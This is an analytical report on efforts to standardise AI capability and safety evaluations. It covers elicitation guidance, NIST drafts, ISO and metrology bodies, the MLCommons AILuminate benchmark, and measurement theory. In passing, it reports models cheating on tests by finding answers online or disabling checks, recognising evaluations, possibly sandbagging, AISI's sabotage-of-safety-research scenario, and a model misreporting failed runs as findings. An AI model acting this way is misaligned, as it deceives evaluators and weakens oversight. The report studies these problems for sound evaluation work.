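Suppose a small firm wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions. Under the guidance, it would first write down why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It would then look through public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions, and reject the unsuitable ones. A benchmark may be unsuitable because it is saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to the top to be told apart, or because it is contaminated, meaning the developer's training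 data included the questions.

The firm would next try different prompts and settings to get the model's best performance. It could easily mislead itself by trying twenty prompts on the same questions and reporting the best score. The Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final test.

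This remedy is expensive if the benchmark is small. Take a benchmark of 200 questions and a model that gets half of them right. If the firm reports a result on all 200, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points in either direction:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

If an evaluator with 200 questions keeps only 20% of them for the final test, it has 40 left and the margin of error grows to more than 15 points, which is larger than many real differences between models. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and notes that an evaluator with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

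AISI's capped and uncapped tests took conflicting approaches to comparability. The Network says scoring rules should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and an evaluator who wants to know what each can do should give each a fair chance. That seems right, though the evaluator must still decide how much effort counts as fair.

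The firm should also record anything that could change the result, including the model version, the amount of reasoning the model does and whether its safeguards are on. It should name the company whose servers run the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example if one has compressed it. It should also explain how it combined repeated attempts, because "the score" could otherwise mean either the average or the chance of at least one success. If a model succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a task, its average score is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which evaluators call pass@10, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

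Afterwards, the firm checks a sample of the automatic grades against human judgements and reads some of the transcripts, especially of failures. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or by disabling a check that they are failing. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model says it suspects a test, the evaluator should report that. But the Network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

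An evaluator who followed all this advice would avoid many errors. But the Network does not set a token budget, a number of attempts or a required margin of error. Two firms could therefore follow the guidance and report quite different scores for the same model, although their readers would be able to see why. Laboratories in a key comparison have similar freedom, but they all measure the same object. The Network's joint tests are closer to a key comparison than its guidance is.

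### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excluded many of the tests that matter most for severe risks:

- tests of agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks;
- safeguard testing, in which testers try to get past a model's protections;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure whether a model makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search;
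- assessments of professional-level skill that need an expert, and the newer "open-world" evaluations;
- the design of new evaluations;
- the interpretation of results.

AISI's simulated 32-step attack falls outside the guidance because it tests an agent. The Network thinks many of the guidance's practices also apply to agents, and for the rest it refers evaluators to other sources, including a protocol from the evaluator METR. AISI says the Network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. Evaluators need that guidance because developers now sell their best models largely as agents, and a question-and-answer benchmark can miss most of what such a model does.

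Leaving out interpretation is easier to defend. If the members tried to agree on what a score means for safety, they would soon be discussing limits, on which their governments may differ. But companies and regulators still have to interpret scores. The Network points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Companies and regulators have to work out for themselves whether a particular test meets these requirements.

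### NIST's drafts

Much of the Network's guidance builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which CAISI released on 30 January 2026. CAISI called the practices preliminary in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, said it wanted to encourage their voluntary adoption, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document is organised around the first two and adds more detail on elicitation. That document, also provisional, still cited the January draft in July.

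CAISI also asked which terms the field should standardise. It had good reason to ask, because the Network says "capability elicitation" where NIST says "performance optimisation". The Network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and warns that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The two groups are cooperating, share a member and have no financial stake in the wording. Their terms still differ, probably because nobody has had the job of standardising them, a job that IUPAC's terminology committee does for chemists.

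In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST addressed the missing error bars. It used a family of statistical models that treat benchmark questions as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, p is 50%. If the question is one unit harder, p drops to 27%. Fitting the equation to many AI models and questions at once gives an estimate of each model's ability and of how uncertain that estimate is, but it doesn't show whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity). NIST tried the approach on 22 models and three common benchmarks, and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

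NIST has since begun to write "SI", for super intelligence, in titles where readers would expect "AI", and the centre's initials have become CAISSI. Two drafts from November 2026 fill some of the gaps. NIST (2026) proposes a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with an emphasis on agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift studies. Both drafts are still open for comment, the second until 22 February, so neither is settled.

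The US government has also been building tests. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that scores AI models on data they have never seen, which prevents developers from training on the answers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026) lists its first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. Those mostly test usefulness, but hidden data would work equally well in a safety test. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre.

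The White House has been much less open. On 3 August 2026 it announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework concerns models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). There are good reasons to keep the tasks in such a test secret, but it is harder to see why the metrics should be secret too. Evaluators in other countries can't adopt or criticise a standard they haven't read.

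### The formal standards committee

ISO writes AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through their joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee published a general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022.

Its series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, adapts an older series on software testing, which covers test processes, techniques and documentation. The overview came out in 2025 as a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or its members aren't ready for a full standard. At that point the committee was still drafting further parts on verification and validation, red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) and the quality of systems that answer text prompts.

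The committee's draft standard 42007 deals less directly with testing. It gives guidance to people who design conformity assessment schemes, under which someone checks whether a product meets stated requirements and may issue a certificate. Martina Paul, who helps lead SC 42's work on conformity assessment, told metrologists in March 2026 that determining whether a language model works correctly quickly becomes complicated, and that a scheme has to define the application narrowly (Rourke, 2026, *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)*).

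A narrow application suits software that reads X-rays but not a general-purpose model, because people who test for dangerous capabilities need to know about uses the developer never intended. SC 42 can therefore supply terminology, procedures and documentation, but evaluators will have to look elsewhere for tasks that show whether a model can run a cyberattack.

### What the metrologists have started

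Paul was speaking at a workshop of BIPM's Forum on Metrology and Digitalization, which advises the International Committee. The forum has a task group on safe and trustworthy AI, whose terms of reference date from February 2025. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI (FORUM-MD-TG-AI)* lists eight tasks for the group. The first is to write a common vocabulary that shows where metrologists and AI researchers use words differently. Others include advising on traceability, uncertainty and bias, examining existing tests, and seeking out AI safety bodies to work with. The group met four times between November 2025 and June 2026.

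Unlike the Network, the forum includes national laboratories from China and Russia, alongside NIST and NPL. China also has its own AI measurement plan. The agenda in BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026) lists speakers from Russia's metrology institute and Huawei's research centre in Ireland. But much of the day was about using AI in measurement, such as software that reads calibration certificates, and so were the task group's own case studies.

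BIPM's *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* gives an optimistic account of the workshop. It reports that Louise Wright of NPL argued that metrologists' usual principles carry over to AI, so testers should define the risk clearly, use traceable test data and attach an uncertainty to a model's outputs. Rourke, who represents the temperature specialists on the forum, took franker notes. One speaker had found that AI developers may be delighted with a success rate of 10% or 50%, which a metrologist would consider terrible. The panel thought that testers should use reference data they fully understand, even if it is noisy, and keep it private so that it doesn't end up in training sets.

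The panel also expected that large AI developers wouldn't take metrology institutes seriously, and concluded that the institutes would do better to work with governments on regulation. That judgement is plausible, though this account comes from one participant's notes on the discussion. Exporters had wanted the 1999 arrangement between laboratories, but the metrologists at Sèvres saw no similar demand from the companies that build the largest models.

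Seven months later, the General Conference adopted Resolution 3, on the digital transformation of the metrology system. A draft with the same title, which Rourke presented in May, encourages the International Committee to advance "digital metrology for artificial intelligence (AI) and complex systems", and gives the quality assurance of large sensor networks as an example. The draft's other two requests concern digital formats for units and measurement data. Governments were thus willing to let metrologists work on AI, but the draft does not commit anyone to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

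Britain has gone further and paid for a programme. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that such institutes have a leading role in building confidence in AI. NPL's Centre for AI Measurement now has a contract worth £10.5 million before tax, or about £2.6 million a year, running from April 2026 to March 2030, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026). The contract is for research on good practice and performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", so it could well cover safety evaluation, although NPL's January announcement also stressed getting assurance tools to market faster and giving Britain a competitive advantage.

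The centre opened on 10 November 2026 with an event that included two short talks on measurement protocols for AI and a panel with a deputy director of AISI (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*). It is too early to expect agreed methods, because in September NPL was still asking companies, regulators and researchers which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

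### AILuminate

MLCommons, by contrast, built a test. The non-profit consortium is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers run AI. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as universities. In December 2024 it released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots.

Each item in AILuminate is a single prompt that tries to get a harmful answer in one of twelve hazard categories:

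- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- sexual content
- privacy
- defamation
- intellectual property
- specialised advice, for example on health, law, money or elections

MLCommons also published a standard that defines which answers count as violations in each category. These definitions are useful because two laboratories could otherwise disagree about whether a general remark on medication was dangerous medical advice.

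Version 1.0 has about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. A developer who could see the official prompts might train a model to refuse exactly those and learn nothing about how it responds to other prompts. Several language models tuned by the MLCommons team for grading assess the answers together, because having people read some 12,000 answers for every system would cost too much.

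The grade depends on how often a system gives violating answers compared with a reference system, which combines the two small, openly available models that did best on the test. The last column below shows what the rules would mean if the reference gave violating answers to 2% of prompts, an illustrative figure.

| Grade | Rule | Violations if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.1% of answers | under 0.1% |
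| Very good | less than half the reference's rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference's rate | over 6% |

No system in the first published results earned "excellent". Two Anthropic models were among those graded "very good", and OpenAI's GPT-4o was graded "good".

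The MLCommons benchmark most closely resembles measurement against a shared reference of all the work on AI so far. It tests every system with the same hidden prompts and graders, and compares the results with the same reference system. That reference is less stable than the kilogram, however. If MLCommons replaces it as small models improve, a grade of "good" will mean something different from one version to the next.

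The automatic graders are another weak point, especially for the top grade. On 12,000 prompts, a system can give at most about a dozen violating answers and still be graded "excellent". Graders that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500 would add about 24 violations, so even a perfect system would miss the top grade. The paper that introduced version 1.0 lists uncertainty in the graders and the restriction to single prompts among the benchmark's limitations. A longer conversation might produce a harmful answer that a single prompt does not.

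The score also counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade. The benchmark tests a model's willingness to give harmful help more than its ability to do so. A model might refuse every request about chemical weapons and still have the knowledge to help someone who got past its safeguards, or it might answer one confidently but wrongly.

MLCommons designed AILuminate in a working group that included academics, companies and people from civil society. MLCommons is not strictly a nongovernmental scientific body, because its full members include companies, some of which build the systems it grades. The ACGIH had a similar conflict of interest, but MLCommons at least lets outsiders read its grading rules and a sample of its prompts.

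MLCommons added a French version of the benchmark in early 2025 and worked on a Chinese one with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. In October 2025 it released a draft, version 0.5, of a companion benchmark that adds jailbreaks to the prompts. Models gave noticeably more violating answers to the jailbreak prompts, so a good grade on the original benchmark is weak evidence of how a system will respond to a user who tries to jailbreak it.

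### The International Science Council and CODATA

The two bodies closest in form to the historical model have done the least on safety evaluation. In 2023 the International Science Council published a framework for evaluating fast-moving digital technologies, including AI, and later turned it into a guide for policymakers. The framework is a checklist of ways a technology might affect people, the economy, the environment and so on, and has no tests to run on a model. The council has also studied how different countries are preparing their research systems for AI.

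CODATA's work on AI is mostly about how scientists should describe and share data so that software can find and combine it. According to BIPM, a CODATA speaker took part in a session on preparing data for AI at the March workshop in Sèvres. Common ways of describing data could one day help evaluators pool their results, but neither body appears to have published a method for testing whether a model is dangerous.

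Nongovernmental scientific bodies could still start work on shared standards, as CODATA started work on the fundamental physical constants three years after it was founded. But CODATA's task group took over a working method and had plenty of data to apply it to. AI evaluators would hand over a few years of scores, many of them obtained under conditions that nobody recorded.

Smaller groups are working on specific parts of the standards. For example, the EvalEval coalition is working on data formats for results, and the AI Evaluator Forum is working on the terms under which outsiders test models. The table shows how far the main bodies have got with each of the five kinds of standard.

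| Body | Vocabulary | Test method | Reference | Reporting format | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Glossary | Guidance for automated tests | None | Principles, but no agreed template | None |
| NIST | Drafts | Draft guidance | Hidden test data, mostly outside safety | Draft guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Published | Partly published | None | Adapted from software testing | None |
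| BIPM's AI task group | Planned | Guidance planned | Discussed | None | None |
| NPL's centre | None yet | Research begun | None yet | None yet | None |
| MLCommons | Hazard definitions | Working benchmark | Hidden prompts and a reference system | Five grades | Grades, but no pass mark |
| International Science Council and CODATA | None for safety tests | None | None | None | None |

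## Do AI systems have stable properties that a test can measure?

Everyone who writes a standard for AI tests assumes that a model has some property to measure. Critics of comparing AI evaluation to physics doubt this. If two laboratories disagree about the gravitational constant, at least one of them is wrong, but two evaluators who disagree about a model's skill at cyberattacks may both be right, because one of them allowed more tokens, wrote a better scaffold or built a network that was easier to attack. Each score would then describe the combination of the model and the test setup.

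*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists four difficulties in measuring AI systems. People want to measure many attributes, such as capability, robustness and fairness, which overlap and lack clear definitions. The systems change. Researchers can't observe most of what interests them and have to infer it from test results. And a system that does well in one setting may do badly in another.

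Some of these difficulties are much more serious than others. They are generally worse for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do.

### What a safety score refers to

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of unclear constructs. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks and records which risks each benchmark covers, how it turns results into numbers and how it connects those numbers to real-world harm.

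| What the benchmark does | Number of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, with no further conversation | 143 | 68% |
| Takes its definitions from an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
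| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes more severe harms from less severe ones | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for its levels of severity | 14 | 7% |

Only two of the benchmarks looked for kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as only indicative. The counts also give an obscure academic benchmark the same weight as a widely used one. Still, the shares are so lopsided that a few coding errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

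Yu and colleagues worry most about what they call a proxy of a proxy. A benchmark's designers turn an idea such as "safety" into a list of harmful requests, then reduce the model's answers to the share of requests it refused, losing information at each step. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, it doesn't follow that users see half as much harm, because nobody has checked how the score relates to harm.

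They suggest one way to repair part of the chain:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests and 84.8% of sexual ones on one benchmark. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14% of requests were hateful or toxic and 5.93% were sexual. The formula gives about one unrefused hateful or toxic request per 15,000 requests and one unrefused sexual request per 110. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 130, although the refusal rates differ by only about 10 percentage points.

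The same paper includes a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet the paper's estimate of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because of an assumption that far more teenagers use it. This partly answers the objection. The rate of inadequate answers could be a property of the model if other testers get the same figure with the same scenarios, but the harm a model causes is not, because it depends on who uses the model and for what.

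### Leaked questions and tests that are too easy

If a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score can rise a good deal. Suppose that a model can really solve half the questions in a benchmark, but its training data contained the answers to a fifth of them and it has memorised those. It scores 60%:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

Those ten extra points exceed the margin of error on a 200-question benchmark, and error bars don't account for them. Outsiders usually can't check for leaks because developers keep their training data private. A developer can also train a model for a benchmark without any leak. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

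CODATA insists that physics laboratories publish their methods in detail, which does not change the quantities they measure, such as the strength of gravity. An evaluator who publishes an AI test in the same detail may ruin it. Evaluators can keep some questions hidden, as MLCommons and NIST do, but other scientists then have to take the quality of those questions partly on trust. That trust isn't always justified. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one and found three flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The developers of the other four had not released enough information for Epoch AI to judge them.

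Benchmarks also stop measuring improvement when models score near the maximum. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these results as the limit of what the tests can measure.

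In the equation NIST uses, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, which implies that a test gets worse at telling models apart as their scores approach 100%. If one model answers 50% of the questions correctly, a model whose ability is one unit higher should get 73%, a gap of 23 questions on a 100-question test. On an easier test of the same length, where the first model gets 98%, the better one should get 99.3%. The same difference in ability then produces a gap of only about one question, which is hard to detect.

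Saturation is therefore a fault in the test and doesn't show that the property being measured is absent. The remedy is a harder test, though harder tests are getting difficult to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, report that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for higher scores, but a person has to grade them, and people are slower and less consistent than a program that checks an answer.

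### Scores that depend on the set-up

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) adapted to its provider. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the foundation that runs the benchmark, according to EconoTimes (2026). A physicist who got such different readings from one object would look for a fault.

Neither result is necessarily faulty. One could define a model's capability as what it can do with the best set-up anyone could give it. That is a definite property, but a test can normally establish only a minimum. CODATA's method treats a result as equally likely to be too high or too low, so averaging results brings the estimate closer to the truth. Poor elicitation, however, only makes a model look weaker. When two careful evaluators disagree for that reason, the higher score is a better estimate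 than a weighted mean. Leaks and cheating raise scores, so evaluators have to rule them out first.

A model's score also depends on the kind of work in the test. Epoch gave leading models tasks from its own office, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the output against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

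Hong and colleagues had earlier suggested that such gaps arise because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that a computer can grade, while much office work involves judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. The code presumably worked, so a test of coding would have missed the error.

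The 17-point gap should also be treated with some caution, because Epoch's October round had only eleven tasks and a different selection might well have produced a different gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. Being "good at real work" evidently involves several abilities, and the two models have different mixtures of them.

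### Models that last a few weeks

Epoch had published results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both averaged 65%, by 23 October, and for their successors by 17 November. Developers would replace such models several times during the eighteen-month tour of a key comparison.

Replacing a model makes its test results less useful, but the model may still have had stable properties while it was in service. Developers don't normally alter a saved version of a model after training. Carbon samples differ in atomic weight, but chemists can record which sample they used. Yu and colleagues recommend that evaluators similarly record the access date, the settings, any compression and a checksum of the model's weights. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can calculate one if a model's weights are downloadable, but otherwise they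 have to rely on the developer.

There is also some direct evidence that whether a particular model can do a particular task is fairly fixed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's records of 26 AI models attempting 228 software tasks, usually several times each. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed. If the outcome had depended only on the model's general ability, the length of the task and luck, the figure would have been about 60%. This matters for evaluators with small budgets, because running one task ten times tells them much less than running ten different tasks.

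### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an object's mass, an AI model's behavior may change when it is measured, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developer intended.

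A model that suspects a test almost everywhere may not be sure it is in one, and it might behave just as well in real use, but nobody can tell from the test alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI places a model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and watches whether it sabotages safety research. The paper also examines whether models can tell the simulation from real deployment. In later tests of this kind, two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never attempted sabotage of their own accord. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were in a test.

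If a model were both deceptive and aware of the test, the result would be worse than no result, since it would reassure people about a model they should distrust. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for such behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine and alter what happens inside a model as it runs. They could then look for signs that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, or try to suppress that recognition and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo would benefit from such access itself, but its reasoning is sound. If a model can tailor its answers to the test, evaluators need evidence other than its answers.

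Capability tests are less affected by whether a model thinks it is being tested. A model could deliberately do badly on them, and evaluators should watch for that, but a model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the attack was real.

### What psychologists and teachers do

Perrier thinks these problems make a formal theory of measurement for AI more necessary. Perrier calls current evaluation "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices" and proposes combining metrology with two other traditions. One is the mathematical theory of when numbers can represent things. For a single scale of capability, any two models must be comparable, and if A is at least as capable as B and B at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Lengths meet both conditions, but AI models often fail the first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra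 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics scale but scored 164 for software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Neither model can be called more capable overall until someone decides how to weight mathematics against software engineering. Models are easier to compare on a narrower ability.

Perrier's paper is an outline and contains no experiments, so it can't show that the programme would work. The programme's third ingredient, however, is psychometrics, which already has a long record of measuring mental traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The people that psychologists and teachers test also change, because they learn, grow older and cram for exams.

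Psychologists still argue about what intelligence is, but they have largely agreed on what test makers have to show. In the United States, three professional associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity by whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. A reading test that is valid for placing pupils in classes might therefore not be valid for judging their teachers.

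The American standards describe five kinds of evidence, and evaluators could collect each of them for a simulated cyberattack:

1. Content: security experts judge whether the steps resemble those of a real attack.
2. Response processes: evaluators read transcripts to see whether the model found the weakness by skill or by a flaw in the test.
3. Internal structure: statisticians check whether models that do well on one task do well on others meant to test the same skill.
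4. Relations to other variables: researchers compare scores with something outside the test, such as success against a defended network.
5. Consequences: someone finds out what happens when people use the score, including whether developers start training for it.

AISI already does some of this. For example, it declines to draw conclusions about well-defended networks from tests on a cyber range without defenders. The fourth kind is the hardest to collect because evaluators have few reliable records of what real attackers achieve with AI.

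These associations are perhaps a closer precedent for AI than the physicists, because they are nongovernmental and agreed on standards without first agreeing on a constant. But their tests benefit from the fact that people resemble one another. Almost anyone who can design an experiment on AI models would suspect their own set-up if a fifth of the runs returned nothing, so an examiner doesn't need to test for that suspicion separately. But GPT-6 Astra mistook such failed runs for a discovery. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test that works for people will work for models, and they may have to check it again for each new generation of models.

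This approach suits capabilities best, but it also helps somewhat with propensities. Psychologists have long known that job applicants flatter themselves on personality tests, and they can compare the answers with how people later behave at work. AI evaluators would need similar records of how models behave in real use.

### Common scales

When new tests replace old ones, scientists can still compare them using models that took more than one. Suppose one model takes tests 1 and 2, and a newer model takes tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show how far apart the models are, so scientists can use the results on tests 1 and 3 to estimate how much harder test 3 is than test 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to many benchmarks at once, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

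The index needs two fixed points, just as the original Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a record at the time.

Comparing models across different tests depends heavily on how the tests are linked. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, first fits its scale to ten "anchor" benchmarks that connect older and newer models and still separate the recent ones. It adds the other benchmarks afterward so that a new one with few results can't distort the whole scale. An international body could help by choosing the anchors and keeping them secure.

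Anyone who builds a common scale still has to choose what to include. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 when Lee compared them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it was five points behind on a rival index. By late October, Epoch's figure for Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166, probably because Epoch updates its estimates as new results come in. These indexes are less settled than temperature scales.

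Another kind of scale uses a unit from outside AI. METR's time horizon, like AISI's, uses the time a skilled person would need for a task, but it sets the threshold at 50% success instead of 80%. A simple form of the calculation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ of the model's horizon − log₂ of the task's length)

Here p is the chance of success and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model might have a horizon of one hour and a b of 0.6, an invented figure. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the right-hand side is 1.2 and the model succeeds 77% of the time. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer than the horizon, which gives −1.8 and a success rate of 14%.

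Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks as a whole, but not between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The tasks went up to only 30 hours, and nobody knows the curve's shape beyond that. Earlier studies found that human time was a poor guide to difficulty for some other kinds of work, including understanding videos.

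The unit itself is rough, because METR typically timed only about four people on each task and had to use an expert's figure instead for 29% of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The scale can therefore show how fast horizons are growing even if the horizons themselves are wrong, but it would be a poor basis for a law that applied to models with a horizon above, say, 40 hours.

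All these scales measure capabilities. Evaluators could perhaps rate safeguards by the hours that skilled testers need to get past them. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, already has a private standard like this for burglary-resistant safes, which it rates by how many minutes they resist experts with specified tools. But a safe-cracker has to drill each safe, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is published, so a model's rating could drop suddenly. Propensities are even harder to rate. A model that sabotages research in one scenario in a hundred may do so because of some detail in that scenario, and there is no obvious reason why its rates of sabotage, flattery and deception should rise and fall together, as a single scale would require.

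### Fixing the procedure instead

Some of the quantities that metrologists measure are defined by the measurement procedure. To measure the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, a tester presses a diamond cone into the metal with a set force and calculates the hardness from the depth of the dent. A different cone or force would give a different number, and neither would be the metal's true hardness. National laboratories still compare their hardness measurements, and engineers find the numbers useful because they have learned from experience how hardness relates to wear.

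An AI standard could work in the same way. A result such as "completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens each and the safeguards off" describes what happened, so it remains true whether or not "skill at cyberattacks" is a single property. Another laboratory with the same model, range and scaffold can check it. A scientific body could agree on the procedure, or only on what evaluators must report, without deciding what capability is.

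A fixed test procedure goes out of date as people find better ways to elicit a model's abilities, so evaluators also need to test the model without restrictions on method and report that result beside the standard score. Developers may also train a model for a procedure they know in advance, a problem that does not arise with steel. Someone still has to find out how the score relates to danger, as engineers did for hardness measurements.

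For capabilities, a fixed procedure makes results comparable over time. It may be even more useful for safeguards, because "safe against attack" means little until someone specifies the attackers' skill, tools and time. For propensities, the procedure shows only how a model behaved in certain scenarios. Ten laboratories could follow it exactly, get the same result, and all be wrong about the model's behaviour in real use if it recognised the scenarios as tests every time. A reporting standard could at least require laboratories to publish how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether its behaviour differed in those cases.

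## Do different evaluators get the same result for the same model?

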